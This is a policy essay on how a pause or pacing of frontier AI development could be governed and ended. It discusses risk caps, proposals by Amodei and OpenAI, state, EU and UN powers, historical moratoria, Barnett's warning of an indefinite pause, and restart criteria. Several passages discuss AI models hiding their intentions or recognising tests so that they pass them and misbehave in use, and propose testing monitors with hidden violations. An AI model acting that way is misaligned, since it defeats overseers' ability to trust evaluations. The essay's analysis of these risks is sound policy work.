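The risk cap needs the most judgement. The regulator would use a weighted average of the outside assessors' estimates. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.4 and 2.7 percent. The average is 1.1 percent, so the company breaks a 1 percent cap. If it persuades the third assessor to say 2.1 percent, the average falls to 0.9 percent and the company complies, though its systems are no safer. METR's existing risk reports contain no such numerical estimates. The AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could use these estimates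 to punish a company it disliked, because bias in a judgement is hard to prove. Compute shares are harder to abuse in this way, since they apply equally to every company.

A monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk either. The group arrived at 1 percent a month by supposing that regulation could hold the total risk to around 40 percent. Three companies, each at the cap, would reach that total in 17 months, and after three years the total would be 66 percent. A regulator would therefore also need to limit the total risk. Even 1 percent a month is lax by the standards of aviation. American rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that per hour.

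### A regulator or a shared standard

Amodei's five principles are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the 60 to 90 day wait, and thresholds that govern the pace. According to Diario TI, they would apply only to frontier companies. These companies would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test models for dangers involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company, much as supervisors do at banks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.

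That is more power than Amodei wanted earlier in the year, when he compared AI to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and asked for the power to block or deter deployment, with safeguards against political favouritism. Blocking only deployment delays release without slowing development, so it is the extension to training and internal use that makes pacing possible.

The wait applies to a model that is "much more capable" than earlier ones, so a company could avoid it by making a series of modest improvements. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. A qualified agency could also extend the wait, but Amodei doesn't specify what evidence would justify an extension or end it, so a 90-day wait could become a pause of unknown length. He also hasn't set values for his capability thresholds yet.

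thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they have teeth. Risk reports are useful when a company takes them seriously, and easy to game when it does not. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and kept another for its actual decisions. He also says that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. METR ran into the same problem with its November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, since Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI. If outsiders can't publish the evidence about a company's speed, other companies have little reason to trust a limit based on it.

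OpenAI relies more on agreement among developers. Altman and Brockman want limits that rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They leave open how anyone would enforce these limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Altman had said in September that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before training runs likely to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He thought companies could begin such work without legislation or an exemption from antitrust law,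 which restricts agreements between competitors.

To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one. But perplexity also depends on how a company divides the text. Suppose one model divides a document into 1,000 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. Another model that predicts the whole document equally well but divides it into 1,250 pieces has a perplexity of 10^(1,000/1,250), or about 6.3, which looks like a large improvement. Companies could correct for this by measuring prediction per character on the same unpublished text.

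Perplexity also misses some kinds of progress, which is a harder problem. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also stays the same when better software makes the same model more capable, as Locus did for Claude Opus 5. A regulator who watched only this number could miss a model becoming more dangerous. OpenAI has published perplexity figures, but they come from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

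### The powers governments already have

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. Amodei writes that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, can't be enforced in court, and gives no one the authority to stop a training run.

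Laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws can give a future regulator evidence, but SB 53 does not let officials halt development because a model is advancing too fast.

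Amodei says a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Diario TI notes that a draft Anthropic bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who says the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight. The wording of the next bill Anthropic supports will be better evidence of its position than either essay.

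The European Union has the strongest existing powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model itself and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A company could keep a model out of Europe and continue to train its successor in the United States, so the Commission can delay a release more easily than it can slow frontier development.

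In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can inspect a company or order it to stop. They could give governments a common account of the evidence, which helped make the ozone treaty work.

Two American lawmakers, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have gone much further by proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban avoids the question of when to restart, but someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

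### How four earlier restrictions ended or lasted

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and called for an international meeting early the next year to review the dangers. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched containment to risk. Some experiments needed only ordinary precautions, others needed sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared.

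That moratorium was short because the scientists had set a date to meet, a specific task, and a way to resume some experiments before others. An AI pause could copy all three. But few laboratories did this research in 1974, and no company depended on it for billions of dollars in revenue. The scientists also largely wrote their own rules, and the public would be less likely to accept that from AI companies that would profit from restarting.

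The US pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists to suspend work already under way. The pause affected 21 projects at first, 10 of which later received exceptions. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review to decide which of the riskiest proposals to fund, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. The review did not settle the dispute, and in May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind. Withholding federal money did not stop privately funded work, and it would be even less effective for AI, because frontier companies don't depend on government grants.

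The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has lasted because governments could change it. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals it covered, by the end of the century. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and governments can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. These changes need a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, and they bind every member without a new treaty. Within five years, governments had replaced the planned halving with a nearly complete phase-out due by 1996. Developing countries had more time and received money to help them comply, while limits on trade discouraged countries from staying outside the treaty.

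Scientists could also check the result in the atmosphere. When emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly after 2012, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. AI leaves no comparable trace, and a country that wants superintelligence has no safe substitute for it, whereas companies had substitutes for CFCs. The voting rule would be easier to apply to AI. Governments could start with a modest limit and tighten or loosen it as evidence arrived, without negotiating a new treaty each time.

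The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an inspector of AI. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an international body to inspect and audit AI systems, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect within a month if that much plutonium in its most easily usable form has gone missing. Nobody knows what amount of compute or which test score would be the equivalent threshold for AI.

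The agency can find a violation, but it can't close a plant. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty required its members to meet after 25 years to decide whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

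### A pause that nobody can end

Matthew Barnett, a sceptic of delay who questions the preference for a human future, thinks a temporary AI pause could easily become indefinite. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Governments might intend this from the start, they might keep extending a short pause, or rules could become so strict that they amounted to a ban. In Germany, a three-month moratorium on nuclear power policy announced in 2011 became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power.

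Barnett expects a pause to be extended because nobody can prove that an AI is safe. If the main fear is that a system hides its intentions, good behaviour in tests won't satisfy a regulator who demands proof. Compute also keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the more progress people expect when it ends, and the more reason they have to extend it again.

Barnett then argues that enforcement would have to become more intrusive every year. He cites estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years and that better methods in one field, computer vision, halved the compute needed about every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of training a given model roughly every seven months, so a training run that costs 1 billion dollars now would cost 1 million dollars in under six years. Even if governments stopped chips from getting cheaper,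 better methods alone would produce the same drop in seven and a half years. Inspectors who once watched a few companies would have to watch universities, small firms and eventually individuals. Countries that refused to join could become extremely rich, much as tax havens profit when other countries raise taxes, and stopping them might require war. He concludes that an indefinite pause would probably need a world government with the powers of a police state.

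OpenAI's leaders raised a similar worry in 2023, writing that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might not work, according to Antena 3.

Such a body would be dangerous even if its founders meant well. It would know where the world's chips were and decide who could use them. A government that captured it could exempt its own military, forbid everyone else to catch up and use existing AI to watch its opponents. This could lead to lock-in, a political arrangement that becomes very hard to reverse. Barnett adds that habits of distrust could survive the pause, as differences between East and West Germany survived reunification.

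Barnett's argument is much stronger against a pause of decades than against one of a year or two. For now, as with Plan A's chip tracking, inspectors would need to watch only a few large companies. Barnett also wrote before AI agents had attacked a real company. He accepted that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the case for catastrophe was too abstract to justify a police state. The incidents of 2026 make the danger less abstract, though they do not show that catastrophe is imminent.

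A race could also end in lock-in. Altman warned in September that one person or company might use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal. Someone who fears concentrated power therefore has to compare the power of a regulator with the power of whoever would win an unregulated race.

### Writing the end of a pause into its rules

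One protection is an expiry date, after which a pause lapses unless governments renew it. Its effect depends on how they vote. Suppose five governments share control, and each is 60 percent likely, independently of the others, to favour resuming development.

| Voting rule | Chance that development resumes |
|---|---|
| All five must agree to resume | 8% |
| A majority decides | 68% |
| All five must agree to continue the pause | 99% |

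The governments hold the same opinions in every row. If each member can veto a restart, the treaty could last for decades even though most members want to end it, while if each can veto renewal, it might end before safety research has achieved anything. One compromise would let a majority renew the pause at first and require a larger majority later, when enforcement has become more intrusive.

An expiry date alone gives weak protection against an indefinite pause, because governments can keep renewing it. If they had an 80 percent chance of renewing each year, the pause would have a 33 percent chance of surviving five renewals. An automatic end could also come at a bad moment, with large stocks of unused compute and no better safeguards. The pause could therefore give way to slow development, perhaps by allowing a small share of compute for capability research and raising that share as developers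 meet further conditions. The Asilomar rules similarly allowed the safer experiments first.

Published restart criteria answer Barnett's point about proof, as long as developers can meet them. A regulator could ask for evidence that failures are rare instead of proof that they are impossible. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model breaks its rules in fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need to run about 30,000 comparable tasks without a violation. Running that many is practical, but a model that recognises tests could pass them and still misbehave in use.

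A better criterion would also test the people and software that watch the model. An outside team could hide 1,000 deliberate violations among the model's ordinary work, and the regulator could allow a restart only if monitors caught at least 990 of them. This would make OpenAI's proposed first threshold concrete. Passing would not show that the same monitors could catch violations by a much more capable model, so developers would have to repeat the test after each step.

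Shared control can also ensure that the people who measure danger are not the ones who gain from a stop or a restart. For instance, independent evaluators might be allowed to stop a training run for two weeks, while a longer stop would require a vote by elected governments and a published reason that a company could challenge in court. A government that wanted to punish one company would then need the cooperation of people it did not appoint.

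These protections work only if the body obeys its own rules. If it refused to let a pause expire, its members' surest remedy would be to leave and restart development themselves. They could do so only if each kept some chips and the skill to use them. The same chips and skill would make a breakout possible, so this safeguard against tyranny would also make the agreement easier to break.
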